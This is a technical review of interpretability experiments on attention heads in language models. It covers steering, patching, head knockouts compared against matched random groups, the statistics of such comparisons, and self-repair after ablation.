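Function-vector heads may still carry the concept. Among multiple-choice prompts alone, three heads that ranked in the top ten for every format grouped the prompts by concept. Opiełka and colleagues therefore say the two kinds of vector differ in abstraction: function vectors encode something like "antonym in multiple-choice format", and concept vectors something like "antonym". They argue that if function vectors contained a shared concept, they would have been similar across formats. This doesn't seem to follow, since a linear probe can find a concept that whole-vector similarity misses. Fitting a probe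 on open-ended prompts and testing it on multiple-choice ones would be a more sensitive check.

### Steering with each kind of head

Steering means adding a vector to the residual stream while the model runs and watching how the output changes. It gives the view its most striking evidence. Opiełka and colleagues averaged each selected head's output over the 50 prompts for one concept in one format, summed the averages into a vector $v$, and added it at the last token of a new prompt, at a chosen layer $\ell$:

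$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha v .$$

The new prompt was deliberately ambiguous. It contained three pairs that illustrated a concept such as antonym, then two English words with their French translations, and then a single English word. Without intervention, the models tend to translate the last word. The experiment tested whether the vector could make them apply the first concept instead, and whether it still could if it came from prompts in another format.

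For the word "salty", the unsteered Llama 3.1 70B gives 49% probability to "sa", the start of the French "salé", and 2% to "sweet". The next table shows which continuations gained the most probability, in percentage points, from an antonym vector.

| Vector built from | English open-ended prompts | French open-ended prompts | English multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| function-vector heads | "sweet" +56 | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | opening bracket +53 |
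| concept heads | "sweet" +49 | "sweet" +54 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vector from French prompts produces a French antonym, since "su" and "dou" are the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux". The one from multiple-choice prompts produces the bracket that comes before an answer letter. The concept vectors produce the same English word each time. This pattern is typical of the larger comparison, which used 100 prompts per concept. Function vectors usually have the stronger effect when the formats match and often lose it when they don't, while concept vectors have a smaller but steadier effect.

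Two further tests support the interpretation. In the larger models, function vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of the French translation almost as much as those from French prompts, although the ambiguous prompts contained no Spanish. The function vectors apparently carry a general signal for "foreign language". In the second test, a concept vector from English antonyms was added to an ambiguous Spanish prompt, and it steered the model towards Spanish antonyms, such as "muerto" (dead) for "vivo" (alive). The concept vector seems to have supplied the antonym relation, while the language came from the prompt.

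However, concept vectors do almost nothing when the prompt contains a word but no examples, whereas function vectors can still start the task. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors seem necessary to start a task and that concept vectors can strengthen one that the prompt already suggests.

The vectors in these tests were also much larger than what the heads add by themselves. The best $\alpha$ was 10 in three models and 15 in the fourth, and each vector came from only one to five heads. Steering shows what a head's output can do when amplified this much, but not whether the model relies on that output in an ordinary run.

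### Patching across formats

Patching might have favoured format-bound heads over heads that carried only the general concept, because each head's normal output came from prompts in the same format as the broken prompt. Opiełka and colleagues checked this in Llama 3.1 70B by patching outputs from prompts in one format into broken prompts in another, for all six combinations of formats.

None of the top five concept heads appeared among the five most effective heads in any combination. In four combinations, three or four of the five most effective heads were function-vector heads from the original list. In the other two, which put open-ended output into multiple-choice prompts, the number was two and one. Those two tests provide little evidence either way, because even the best head raised the probability of the right answer by only 0.02 and 0.01, compared with 0.12 to 0.41 in the other four.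 The four informative combinations all support the original finding that function-vector heads restore the answer across formats and the leading concept heads do not.

This is strong evidence that the two scores pick out different heads with different effects. But the experiment only selected, patched and steered heads, and did not knock any out. It therefore leaves open whether the model needs the concept heads, especially if many of them carry the concept redundantly.

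### Detection or backup

Opiełka and colleagues offer two explanations for why concept heads exist if they do not drive the answer. Concept heads might detect the relation and pass it to function-vector heads, which then execute it. This fits earlier findings that some internal features respond whenever a text mentions, for example, a capital city, while others respond just before the model names one. Alternatively, the two groups might not interact, and the concept heads might be a backup circuit that matters only when the main one fails. This is also plausible, because the two groups sit at similar depths and patching concept heads has only weak effects.

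The two hypotheses predict different results for a knockout. Write $L(F)$ for the loss in performance after removing the function-vector heads, $L(C)$ for the loss after removing the concept heads, and $L(F \cup C)$ for the loss after removing both. If concept heads work only by informing function-vector heads, removing them should hurt, but it should cost nothing more once the function-vector heads are gone:

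$$L(C) > 0, \qquad L(F \cup C) \approx L(F).$$

If the concept heads are a pure backup, removing them alone should hardly matter, because the main circuit still works. Removing both groups should then cost more than the two separate losses together:

$$L(C) \approx 0, \qquad L(F \cup C) > L(F) + L(C).$$

The hypotheses also differ in how likely they make a double dissociation. Under the detection-and-execution hypothesis, removing the concept heads damages both the concept and the answer, so only removing the function-vector heads can have a selective effect. A full double dissociation would therefore be most likely if the concept heads were a backup and normally contributed nothing to the answer.

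### Removing the heads in 17 models

Some of the same researchers ran the knockouts in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, a preprint from September 2026. The task uses abstract patterns instead of the word relations above. Each prompt shows seven symbols or words, such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", and the model has to supply the eighth, here "risk". There are eight patterns, and each question follows three solved examples of the same pattern. The 17 models have between 3 and 72 billion parameters and include Llama, Qwen 2.5, Phi-4 and a version of Llama trained on outputs from the DeepSeek-R1 reasoning model.

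The researchers ranked the heads of each model by three scores:

- The function-vector score estimates how much restoring a head would help on open-ended prompts whose pattern had been scrambled.
- The concept score is an RSA over 1,200 prompts, which show the eight patterns in English words, German words and symbols, each with open-ended and multiple-choice answers.
- The brain score compares a head's outputs with electrical brain activity recorded while people solved the same patterns with icons. It asks whether two patterns that produce similar brain signals over the front of the head also produce similar outputs from the attention head.

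They then zeroed heads cumulatively from the top of each list, at every token position, and measured accuracy on 200 English multiple-choice prompts. They subtracted the average accuracy after removing the same number of heads in random order, but used only five random orders.

| Heads removed in order of | Largest average loss beyond random | Share of heads removed at that point | Models in which the loss was worse than random |
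|---|---|---|---|
| function-vector score | 42.6 points | 12.5% | 17 of 17 |
| concept score | 20.7 points | 19.5% | 17 of 17 |
| brain score | 12.8 points | 24.5% | 15 of 17 |

(The last column averages over the first 30% of heads removed.)

The intact models average about 63% on this task, so a loss of 42.6 points more than random removal causes is large. In Llama 3.1 70B, removing the top 125 heads on the function-vector list, 2.4% of the total, cut accuracy from 71.5% to below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. Removing 800 cut it to zero. The result is more impressive because the researchers chose these heads using open-ended prompts and tested them on multiple-choice ones.

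The second row is hard to reconcile with the view that separate heads produce the answer and hold the concept. Removing heads by concept score also hurt accuracy more than random removal in every model, though the peak loss was about half as large as when heads were removed by answer score. If the split were clean, removing the concept heads would not affect behaviour. The sweep found that both groups matter for the answer, but the answer heads matter much more. This also counts against the concept heads being purely a backup circuit, since removing a backup should do no harm while the main circuit works.

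The brain scores fit the same gradation. They hardly correlate with the function-vector scores in any model (0.017 on average), and their correlation with the concept scores ranges from −0.20 to 0.33. Ranking heads by how closely they resemble something outside the model still finds heads with some effect on accuracy, but it finds far fewer of the important ones.

It is less clear how to interpret the 20.7 points. At their peaks, the knockouts removed very large groups of heads. In a model with 5,120 heads, 19.5% is about 1,000, whereas the vectors that steered Llama 3.1 70B so consistently came from five. A head ranked 900th on the concept list may have very little to do with the concept. Also, if the two lists overlap more than chance predicts, as they did for the word relations, removing the top concept heads also removes an unusually large number of function-vector heads, and random removal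 doesn't correct for this. Removing only concept heads that rank low on the function-vector list could test whether this overlap matters.

The two peaks are not directly comparable either, because they occur at different group sizes. Random removal does more damage as the groups grow, which leaves less accuracy for a chosen group to destroy beyond that. All the curves must return to zero when no heads are left. So the two-to-one ratio is only a rough guide to how much more function-vector heads matter.

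The sweep removed one list at a time, so it did not test the predictions about $L(F \cup C)$. Accuracy would be a poor measure for that test at large group sizes. If accuracy is already zero without the function-vector heads, removing more heads cannot lower it, and the result would look the same as detection followed by execution. Using small groups or measuring the log-probability of the right answer would avoid this problem.

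### Heads that track the context

Another kind of head provides evidence for a chain from detection to execution. *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) studies how induction heads predict the next token when the current one has had different successors. Suppose a text consists of three chunks in random order, "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a". The token "c" is followed by "a" in the second of these chunks but by "b" in the third, so the model can't rely only on what followed "c" before. It also has to identify which chunk it is in.

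Each real sequence arranged the same eight random tokens in four different orders and repeated each order eight times, for 256 tokens in all. A harder version arranged these eight-token chunks into larger units that also repeated. Three Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters learned to predict both kinds of sequence, and some induction heads in their later layers learned to attend to the successor from the right chunk. Zeroing all induction heads reduced the two smaller models' performance to chance, while zeroing the same number of other heads had little effect.

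To find out how induction heads get this information, Saanum and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the output of every head to predict whether the current chunk was of the same type as the one before. They called heads with a probe accuracy above 85% context-matching heads. Like concept heads, these were therefore selected for what can be read from their outputs. Zeroing the context-matching heads sharply reduced the models' accuracy and made the induction heads worse at choosing the right successor. Zeroing equal numbers of random heads with low probe accuracy reduced the models' accuracy much less. The results were similar in four further models from the Gemma, Llama, SmolLM and Qwen3 families.

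A test on a single pair of heads shows the chain most clearly. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, one context-matching head in layer 13 makes each token attend to the token just before it. Earlier work had found that induction heads need heads of this type to identify successors. Saanum and colleagues found that zeroing this head specifically disrupted the use of context by an induction head in layer 14. The induction head still attended mostly to successors of earlier copies of the current token, but it almost completely lost its preference for those in the right chunk.

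The similar depths of concept heads and function-vector heads are weak evidence that they work in parallel. Heads in layers 13 and 14 would look like neighbours in any plot of average scores by layer, yet layer 13 feeds into layer 14.

Context-matching heads also count against any general rule that heads chosen for what they represent are not the ones that drive behaviour, because these heads do both. This may be because of the task. A model cannot predict these sequences without knowing the chunk, but it can find an antonym with a representation that works in only one format. Saanum and colleagues doubt whether their circuit is powerful enough for abstract relations.

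### Learned order against stepwise reasoning

In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim about two mechanisms, but they begin with a theory of behaviour and choose their interventions to test it. They study transitive inference, such as concluding that Leo is taller than Owen because Leo is taller than Max and Max is taller than Owen.

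There are two ways to solve such problems. A system that has learned the order of some familiar items can store each item's place in the order and compare two places directly, which Russin and colleagues call geometric inference. For new items it has to go through the stated relations one at a time, which they call algebraic inference. The two methods should make opposite kinds of mistake. If the stored places are slightly noisy, items far apart in the order are easier to tell apart. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability of a right answer for two items $d$ places apart is

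$$P(\text{correct} \mid d) = \Phi(d / \sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $\sigma = 3$ this rises from 63% for neighbours to 98% for items six places apart. Stepwise reasoning becomes *less* accurate with distance, because a longer chain has more places to go wrong or run out of time. Forty human participants showed both effects, and so did 15 of the 18 language models in the comparison.

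The knockouts followed. In Qwen3-32B, Russin and colleagues removed the 32 heads, out of 4,096, that attended most to the relevant statements while the model reasoned. They also erased the direction in the residual stream that encodes an item's place in a familiar order, such as US states by population. For the erasure, let $\mu$ be the average residual vector, $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of its entries, and $b$ the covariance of each entry with the item's rank in the order. Then

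$$u = \frac{\Sigma^{-1/2} b}{\lVert \Sigma^{-1/2} b \rVert}, \qquad a = u^\top \Sigma^{-1/2} (h - \mu), \qquad h' = h - a\, \Sigma^{1/2} u .$$

The number $a$ is the item's position along the rank direction, and the last step removes it. In the activity used to fit the direction, no entry of $h'$ then correlates with the item's rank, so a linear probe cannot predict the rank from $h'$. The researchers applied the edit at every layer, wherever a prompt or the model's own reasoning mentioned an item.

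Erasing the direction lowered accuracy on direct questions about familiar states but not accuracy after reasoning. Removing the 32 heads lowered accuracy after reasoning and had little effect on the direct questions. Erasing a random direction or removing random heads changed little. The same pattern appeared with orderings of countries and cities by population, and in ten small transformers trained from scratch, in which the researchers removed 2 of 32 heads.

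This result satisfies the crossing condition, and it is more persuasive than a crossing found by searching through head groups because a theory predicted it in advance. Some of it was almost bound to happen, though. The direct questions to Qwen3-32B came with no relations in the prompt, so the heads that read relations had none to read. Invented heights for people's names have no learned order, so erasing the direction for learned order could hardly matter. The most informative case is a prompt that states familiar items in reversed order, because the model can use either the stated order or the learned one, and they lead to different answers. In this case too, removing the heads impaired the reasoned answers and erasing the direction did not.

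Russin and colleagues call the mechanisms "largely independent", which describes their use after training. While the network is learning, the two methods apparently compete. When the researchers disabled the two heads in the small networks during further training on a fixed order, the networks later did better on direct questions about pairs they had not seen together.

The study shows a double dissociation between two behaviours, because both outcomes are accuracies. But one of its interventions erases the representation of the learned order, and this changes the answers, so the models do use that order. A large model may not rely on it alone, because reversing the direction drove the small networks below chance but only moved Qwen3-32B down towards chance.

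### Both measures after the same knockout

None of these four studies provides both halves of a dissociation between behaviour and representation. The 17-model sweep measured accuracy after removing function-vector heads and after removing concept heads, but did not measure the representation in either case. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* did measure the representation in a separate test on Llama 3.1 70B, but that test instead removed heads that attend to repeated symbols.

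Testing the function-vector heads needs only one more measurement on an existing knockout, the concept RSA of the concept heads after the function-vector heads are removed. The concept heads are harder to test because the knockout would remove the best heads for reading the concept. An experimenter could remove half of them and measure the other half. If the score stayed high, the removed heads might have had no part in building the concept, or the remaining heads might have computed it independently.

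## The view that a knockout means little without a matched random group

Removing enough heads makes a language model worse, whichever heads they are. A loss of ten points after a knockout is therefore hard to interpret by itself. The claim worth testing is that the chosen heads do more harm than comparable heads, and the answer depends on which heads count as comparable. Write $L(S)$ for the loss after removing the chosen group $S$, and let $R$ be a random group drawn under some set of constraints. The quantity of interest is

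$$\Delta = L(S) - \mathbb{E}[L(R)] .$$

Different constraints give different expectations, so the same knockout can look unusually harmful against one kind of random group and unusually harmless against another.

In the preprint *Inherited Heads*, Das (2026) observes that beating a matched random baseline has become a standard form of evidence, and argues that a single random draw is not enough to show that a group has done so. In another preprint, *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) make the same criticism of two recent studies of heads that attend to images, each of which compared its heads with one random group.

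### Number of heads and layer

The simplest random group has as many heads as the chosen one. This rules out the explanation that any group of that size would have done as much damage, but it doesn't control for which layers the heads are in. Chosen heads often cluster in a few layers, while random heads are spread over the whole model, so a difference in damage may come from the layers rather than the particular heads.

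The 17-model sweep in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* matched its random groups only on the number of heads. In that sweep, removing repetition heads, which attend to the symbols that occur more than once in a pattern, lowered accuracy by up to 11.2 points more than removing random heads. Another experiment in the paper, on Llama 3.1 70B, suggests how much it matters to match on layer as well. The researchers removed the 130 strongest repetition heads, which lie in layers 16 to 35 of 80, and compared them with random heads drawn in the same layer proportions. Removing just 25 of these random heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.090, while removing the 130 repetition heads lowered it by 0.059. The researchers didn't test 130 random heads from those layers, but removing that many would very probably do more harm than removing 25. Repetition heads therefore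 seem unimportant compared with other heads in the same layers, even though they seem important compared with heads from anywhere in the model.

Das calls a random group band-matched if its heads are drawn uniformly from the range of layers that the chosen heads span, and layer-matched if it has the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen group. Suppose a chosen group of 30 heads has one in layer 10, 28 in layer 20 and one in layer 30. A band-matched group of the same size would spread over all 21 layers and have only one or two heads in layer 20.

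Das compared layer-matched and band-matched groups in audio language models, which had to describe what one of six speakers in a recording was talking about. Instead of knocking heads out, Das steered them by adding a constant to the attention scores of 100 heads, so that they attended to one speaker's part of the recording. A trial succeeded if the model then described what that speaker was talking about. In Ultravox, a model built on Llama 3.1 8B, steering the chosen heads succeeded on 99.0% of trials. Ten layer-matched random groups ranged from 0.7% to 66.3%, averaging 25.0%. Both band-matched groups did better than eight of those ten.

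Das concludes that the two controls disagree. With just two band-matched groups, the evidence for this is only suggestive. If all twelve groups came from the same distribution, these two would both rank in the top four 9% of the time (6 in 66). But the result does show that a looser match isn't always easier to beat.

A layer-matched random group is also a fair comparison only for the group whose layers it copies. A second list of 100 heads in Ultravox, ranked by how much attention they paid to the relevant speaker, succeeded on 1.7% of trials, a lower rate than the random groups. Das does not claim that this list is worse than random, because its heads had an average layer of 6.2, compared with 22.8 for the random groups, and 84 of the 100 were in layers that the random groups never sampled.

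### Attention to the relevant input

Two heads in the same layer can still differ in what they attend to. If a group of heads matters for questions about images, perhaps any heads that attend strongly to images would matter as much.

Kadir and Sonntag tested this in Qwen3-VL-8B, which answers questions about images. They showed the model strips of six pictures, asked about one of them, and ranked the heads by how much attention each sent to that picture. They varied the question type, the picture source, and the text position from which they measured attention, which gave 12 lists. They took the top 100 heads from each.

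The test is narrower than a knockout because it only stops the heads from attending to the image, so they still process text. The model sees a photograph and picks its subject from four options. The score is the drop in the probability of the right answer, minus the drop when the photograph is unrelated to the options. The second drop was close to zero for every list, so the score is essentially the first drop.

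Each list of heads was compared with 20 random groups matched by layer and another 20 matched by both layer and attention to images. To match attention, heads were ranked by how much they attended to images and divided into fifths, and each random head was drawn from the same fifth as the head it replaced.

| Where attention was measured | Lists | Scores | Beat all 20 layer-matched groups | Beat all 20 layer- and attention-matched groups |
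|---|---|---|---|---|
| last token of the prompt | 4 | −0.009 to 0.002 | 0 | 0 |
| tokens of the generated answer | 4 | 0.010 to 0.038 | 3 | 4 |
| tokens of the question | 4 | 0.036 to 0.126 | 4 | 4 |

All four lists from the last token failed against both kinds of control. Two of them follow the published recipe for "gaze heads", which its inventors validated by steering. One list from the answer tokens also failed against the layer-matched groups, because one of those 20 groups scored at least as high as the list. The other seven lists beat all 40 of their random groups.

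Matching on attention therefore removed none of the effect, though the match was rough because the random heads covered a narrower range of attention to images than the chosen ones. In a more direct and convincing check, Kadir and Sonntag took the 100 heads with the most attention to images, regardless of the question, and stopped them from attending to the image. The score was −0.002, so strong attention to the image is not enough to make a group of heads necessary.

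### Several features at once

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, used a stricter control. They studied small Pythia models on unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", but for a short period early in training the models prefer the repeated name, "John". Dahiya and Blondin trace this partly to heads that copy "John" to the end of the sentence. When they replaced these heads' outputs at the final position with averages from prompts in which no name was repeated, the models' preference for the correct name improved.

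General damage is an unlikely explanation for an improvement, but replacing other heads might have helped too. For each copying head, they therefore looked in the same layer for heads that were similar in six respects:

- attention to the first mention of the repeated name
- attention to its second mention
- attention to the other name
- the size of the head's output
- how strongly that output favours the repeated name
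- how well the vector the head reads at the first mention identifies the name there

They built 200 control groups in this way. In the released 160-million-parameter model, replacing the 21 copying heads improved the margin between the two names by 1.092, while replacing the control groups changed it by between −0.023 and 0.056. In a separately trained model of the same design, replacing the 12 copying heads improved the margin by 0.319, and the best control group improved it by 0.316. On a stricter measure that included a third name, the best control group gave slightly more improvement than the copying heads, at 0.250 against 0.240.

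The near-tie is hard to interpret. The copying heads may be less special in the second model, or the best control groups may have contained copying heads that the selection missed, since the last two features on the list nearly define copying. Matching on each additional feature rules out a rival explanation but also makes the control group more like the chosen one. A group that matched on everything would necessarily have the same effect. The experimenter therefore needs some idea of how the heads work to match on nuisances, such as layer, but not on the mechanism itself.

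Small models also have few candidate heads for a matched group. In two layers of the released model, four of the 12 heads are copying heads, which leaves only eight to choose from.

### Total damage

All of these controls match the groups before the knockout and compare the harm afterwards. Damage matching instead selects random groups whose removal does as much harm as removing the chosen heads. It can't show that removing the chosen heads is unusually harmful, but it helps to interpret the other measure in a dissociation. A concept may remain readable after the chosen heads are removed, but this would be unremarkable if any equally harmful knockout left it readable. A random group whose removal lowers accuracy ten times as much can't be used to check this.

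The experimenter first measures the chosen group's loss, $L^*$. The next step is to find the size $n$ at which $m$ random groups have the same loss on average:

$$\bar L(n) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(R_i^{(n)}\big) \approx L^* .$$

Larger groups usually do more harm, so bisection can find $n$. If 128 random heads do too much harm, the search tries 64. If 64 also do too much, the right size is below 64, so the search tries 32. If 32 do too little, it tries 48, and so on. Each step halves the range, so seven steps narrow 128 sizes down to one. The weak point is noise, because $\bar L(n)$ comes from a handful of random groups, and one unusual group can send the search into the wrong half.

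*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* used groups of 25 random heads to match the damage from knocking out 130 repetition heads. It drew the random heads from those that favoured neither repeated symbols nor the odd one out. The match was imperfect. Knocking out five such groups, one at a time, reduced log-probability by about 1.5 times as much on average as knocking out the repetition heads, but reduced accuracy by less, 3.8 points against 5.5. The accuracy loss ranged from 0 to 8.5 points across the five groups. A group matched on one measure may therefore not match on the other.

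Matching groups by damage rules out total harm as an explanation, but the groups then differ in size again. Knocking out 25 heads also removes far fewer independent directions from the residual stream than knocking out 130, which is the reason for rank-matched controls.

Kadir and Sonntag dealt with general damage in another way, by testing groups of heads whose knockout they expected to be harmful. Stopping one group of 400 random heads from attending to text lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.78 on questions that needed no image, so the model clearly relies on those heads. Stopping them from attending to the image gave a score of only 0.025, compared with 0.125 for the best list of 100 heads. This is good evidence that the effect of the chosen heads is specific to images, and it didn't require finding groups that do equal damage.

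### When random heads do more harm

The 17-model sweep also ranked heads by how closely their attention followed the odd one out in a pattern, such as "risk" in a row of "hat"s. Removing these novelty heads did less harm than removing random heads, by 14 points with 30% of heads removed. The harm never exceeded that of random removal by more than 0.3 points. In Llama 3.1 70B, removing the top 800 novelty heads lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, while the median of the random orderings was already below 50%.

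Novelty heads could still be useful despite this result. Removing 30% of heads at random also removes, on average, 30% of the function-vector heads, and the model can spare very few of those. Any ranking that leaves the most important heads until later will look harmless next to random removal. Random removal is also a very lenient standard with groups this large, so removing a chosen group could lower Llama 3.1 70B's score by 20 points and still appear less harmful than random removal.

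A head's layer seems to matter here too. As another control for the repetition heads, the researchers removed 130 novelty heads from roughly the same layers, and accuracy fell by 15 points, nearly twice the loss from removing the 800 top-ranked novelty heads. The heads' location may explain more of the damage than their attention to the odd symbol.

A single random draw can also distort the average. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) removed whole layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B. Six of the model's 24 layers use ordinary attention, and the other 18 use a variant that needs less computation. The paper measured perplexity, the exponential of the model's average loss per token, where lower is better.

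| Layers removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| none | 7.6 |
| the six attention layers | 625 |
| six random layers, average of five draws | 41,154 |
| the one draw that included the first layer | 204,370 |
| the other four draws, average | 350 |

On average, random removal does 66 times as much damage as removing the attention layers, but Borobia and colleagues say this figure needs caution because the draws vary so much. Without the one extreme draw, removing the attention layers does more damage than removing random ones. The paper does not give the median, but it has to be one of the four lower values and can't be above about 700.

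Standardising the result doesn't help, because the five draws have a standard deviation of 81,609, which puts perplexities of 625 and 350 both half a standard deviation below the mean. Averaging the losses before taking the exponential reduces the effect of the extreme value. The random average then comes to at most about 1,250, which is twice the figure for the attention layers instead of 66 times. Another remedy would have been to exclude the first layer from the random draws, since it is not one of the six attention layers.

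Heads are probably just as unequal. Their importance seems to be heavy-tailed, meaning a few heads account for much of the total. Imagine a model with 1,024 heads, where removing any of three critical heads lowers accuracy by 40 points per head and removing the others has no effect. A random group of 50 heads has a 14% chance of including at least one critical head. The mean loss is about 6 points and the median loss is zero. A chosen group whose removal lowers accuracy by 4 points is therefore less harmful than the average random group, but more harmful than 86% of random groups. An experimenter who draws five random groups has a 47% chance of missing all three critical heads and concluding that random removal is harmless. If any of the five groups includes a critical head, their average loss will be at least 8 points.

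The mean suits someone who wants to shrink a model by removing heads at random, because it gives the expected harm. The median describes a typical group. To decide whether particular heads are special, it is safer to count how many random groups do at least as much harm as those heads, because an extreme group then counts only once, however extreme it is. The 17-model sweep uses the mean of five random orderings to compare models and the median for Llama 3.1 70B, and with so few orderings the two could differ considerably.

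### How many random groups

Such a count gives a Monte Carlo p-value. If $k$ of $B$ random groups do at least as much harm as the chosen group, then

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1} .$$

The added 1 stands for the chosen group itself. If that group were another random draw, each of the $B+1$ groups would be equally likely to do the most harm, so the chosen group would do the most harm with probability $1/(B+1)$. This is also the smallest p-value the test can give. The last column of the table shows this p-value after the Holm correction for 12 tests, which multiplies the smallest of the 12 p-values by 12.

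| Random groups | Smallest possible p | After correction for 12 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.167 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.57 |
| 250 | 0.004 | 0.048 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.012 |

Kadir and Sonntag first compared each of their 12 lists with 20 random groups, which was too few for any list to pass the usual 5% threshold after correction, however strong its effect. So they drew 250 layer-matched groups for the two lists with the highest scores. Both lists beat all 250, by 17.5 and 19.2 standard deviations, and passed with a corrected p-value of 0.048. Five other lists had also beaten all their earlier controls but did not get more draws. They could not have passed, so their failure to do so is not evidence against them.

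Beating 20 random groups is a fairly weak result even without a correction. A group that does more harm than 95% of random groups has a 36% chance of beating all 20.

A small p-value also doesn't imply a large effect. Dahiya and Blondin report a p-value of 0.005, the lowest possible value with 200 control groups, for both of their 160-million-parameter models on the two-name measure. The copying heads beat the best control by more than 1.0 in one model but by only 0.003 in the other. In Kadir and Sonntag's second test on grids of four photographs, two of the lists that had failed earlier beat all 100 random groups, but with scores of only 0.004 and 0.001 out of a possible 0.716. The random groups hardly varied, so even a negligible effect was enough to beat them all.

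A single matched random group can also mislead, as Das's audio experiment shows. Five random, layer-matched groups of 29 heads steered Ultravox on between 0.8% and 65.0% of trials, while the chosen 29 heads did so on 38.3%. Against only one of these groups, the chosen heads could have looked much better or much worse than random. Das reports that one comparison had the wrong sign until four more draws corrected it. In a second model, Qwen2-Audio, five groups of 34 heads differed by only 2.5 percentage points, and Das has no explanation for the contrast.

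An interval calculated by resampling the test items would not reveal this problem. The variance of a random group's score on $n$ items has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score}) = \sigma^2_{\text{groups}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{n} .$$

Resampling items estimates only the second part. For the 120 trials in the Ultravox test, it would give an interval of about 9 points either side of 38.3% if the trials were independent. The difference between random groups was far larger, and more trials would not have reduced it.

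Scores for random groups may vary unusually widely under steering. When Kadir and Sonntag steered heads in their vision model, single random groups scored from −0.34 to 0.84 on a scale from −1 to 1, and none of the 12 lists beat all its layer-matched groups. When they blocked attention to the image instead, the standard deviation across 250 random groups was only 0.007. The spread for ordinary knockouts may fall between these two, so an experimenter has to measure it for each model and intervention.

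The random orderings in the 17-model sweep provide less independent data than the number of points on their curves suggests. Each of the five is a shuffled list of all the model's heads, and the researchers removed the first head on the list, then the first two, three, five, eight and so on. The five groups of any one size are independent of each other, but each group contains all the smaller groups from the same list. In Llama 3.1 70B, the group of 800 heads includes all 500 heads of the next smaller group, whereas two independently drawn random groups of these sizes would share about 78. If a critical head is third on the list, its loss affects every point on that list's curve from three heads onward.

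The smallest possible p-value for one model in this sweep is therefore 0.167, no matter how many sizes the curve covers. The sweep also compares every chosen ranking with the same five random orderings, so an unlucky ordering shifts every result in the same direction. Removing function-vector heads did more harm than random removal in all 17 models, which is stronger evidence, although many of these models are closely related. For Llama 3.1 70B, the five random curves took 90 runs, not counting the final point at which no heads remain. The same number of runs could have tested 90 separate random groups of a single size, with a smallest possible p-value of about 0.01.

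## The view that knockouts cannot separate functions cleanly

Sceptics accept that removing a particular group of heads can harm a task more than removing any matched random group. They doubt that this shows those heads perform the task and the others don't, because the rest of the model responds to the removal in ways that can hide a head's contribution.

### Later layers can make up for a missing one

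*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer was removed from a language model, a later attention layer often became more important and partly replaced it, an effect called self-repair. Researchers had already found "backup heads" in GPT-2 small and suspected that they came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, which encourages redundancy. The 7-billion-parameter model in this study was trained without dropout but still showed self-repair.

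McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's importance in two ways, on 1,209 unfinished factual statements such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". Both measures use the logit of the model's preferred next token, the score that the model converts into a probability. A layer's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to this logit. Its total effect is how much the logit falls when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts and let all later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because later layers also lose an input they may need.

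The difference comes from compensation. If $D$ is the direct effect and $C$ is what the later layers restore, the loss that an experimenter sees is

$$L = D - C .$$

In the middle layers $C$ was about 70% of $D$, so removing a layer that contributes 1.0 to the logit would lower the logit by only about 0.3. Part of the compensation came from later attention layers, and the rest came from late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading token and lowered it less after the knockout. Early layers, by contrast, had large total effects but almost no direct effects, because so much of the later computation depends on them. A small drop in the logit is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant, and ranking components by that drop may put them in the wrong order.

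These experiments removed whole layers at the last token, so the 70% may not apply to groups of heads. McGrath and colleagues also measured repair only in the answer, which left open whether later layers replace the missing internal features too. If later layers restore the answer but not the features, a knockout will appear to damage only the representation, even though the removed heads also contributed to the behaviour.

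Some self-repair needs no other head or layer to change its output. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the final residual vector by a measure of its size. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed a head and froze everything after it except this normalisation, and the model still recovered a significant part of the lost logit. Suppose the final vector has size 10 and contributes 20 units towards the right answer, 4 of them from one head in the last layer. The logit is 20/10 = 2.0. Without the head, 16 units remain, which would give a logit of 1.6 if the size stayed at 10. But removing the head also shrinks the vector, say to 9, so the logit is 16/9, or about 1.78. It has fallen by 0.22 instead of 0.40.

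Normalisation scales all the logits by nearly the same factor, so it can reduce a loss in log-probability but has little effect on accuracy. RSA based on cosine similarity is also unaffected by changes in a vector's length. Two measures taken after the same knockout may therefore include different amounts of repair.

### Four heads that matter together

In the preprint *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) gives an example of heads that seem unimportant when removed one at a time. Xu trained a small model, with 51 million parameters and 128 heads, on children's stories. Some of the texts stated a secret code word and later asked for it. Four heads in the first layer stood out because their outputs began to vary with the code word at about the time the model learned the task. Xu then zeroed these heads separately and together.

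| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.843 | |
| head 3 | 0.831 | 0.012 |
| head 6 | 0.807 | 0.036 |
| head 14 | 0.772 | 0.071 |
| head 15 | 0.596 | 0.247 |
| all four together | 0.151 | 0.692 |
| four others (0, 1, 5 and 7) | 0.847 | −0.004 |
| all 16 | 0.129 | 0.714 |

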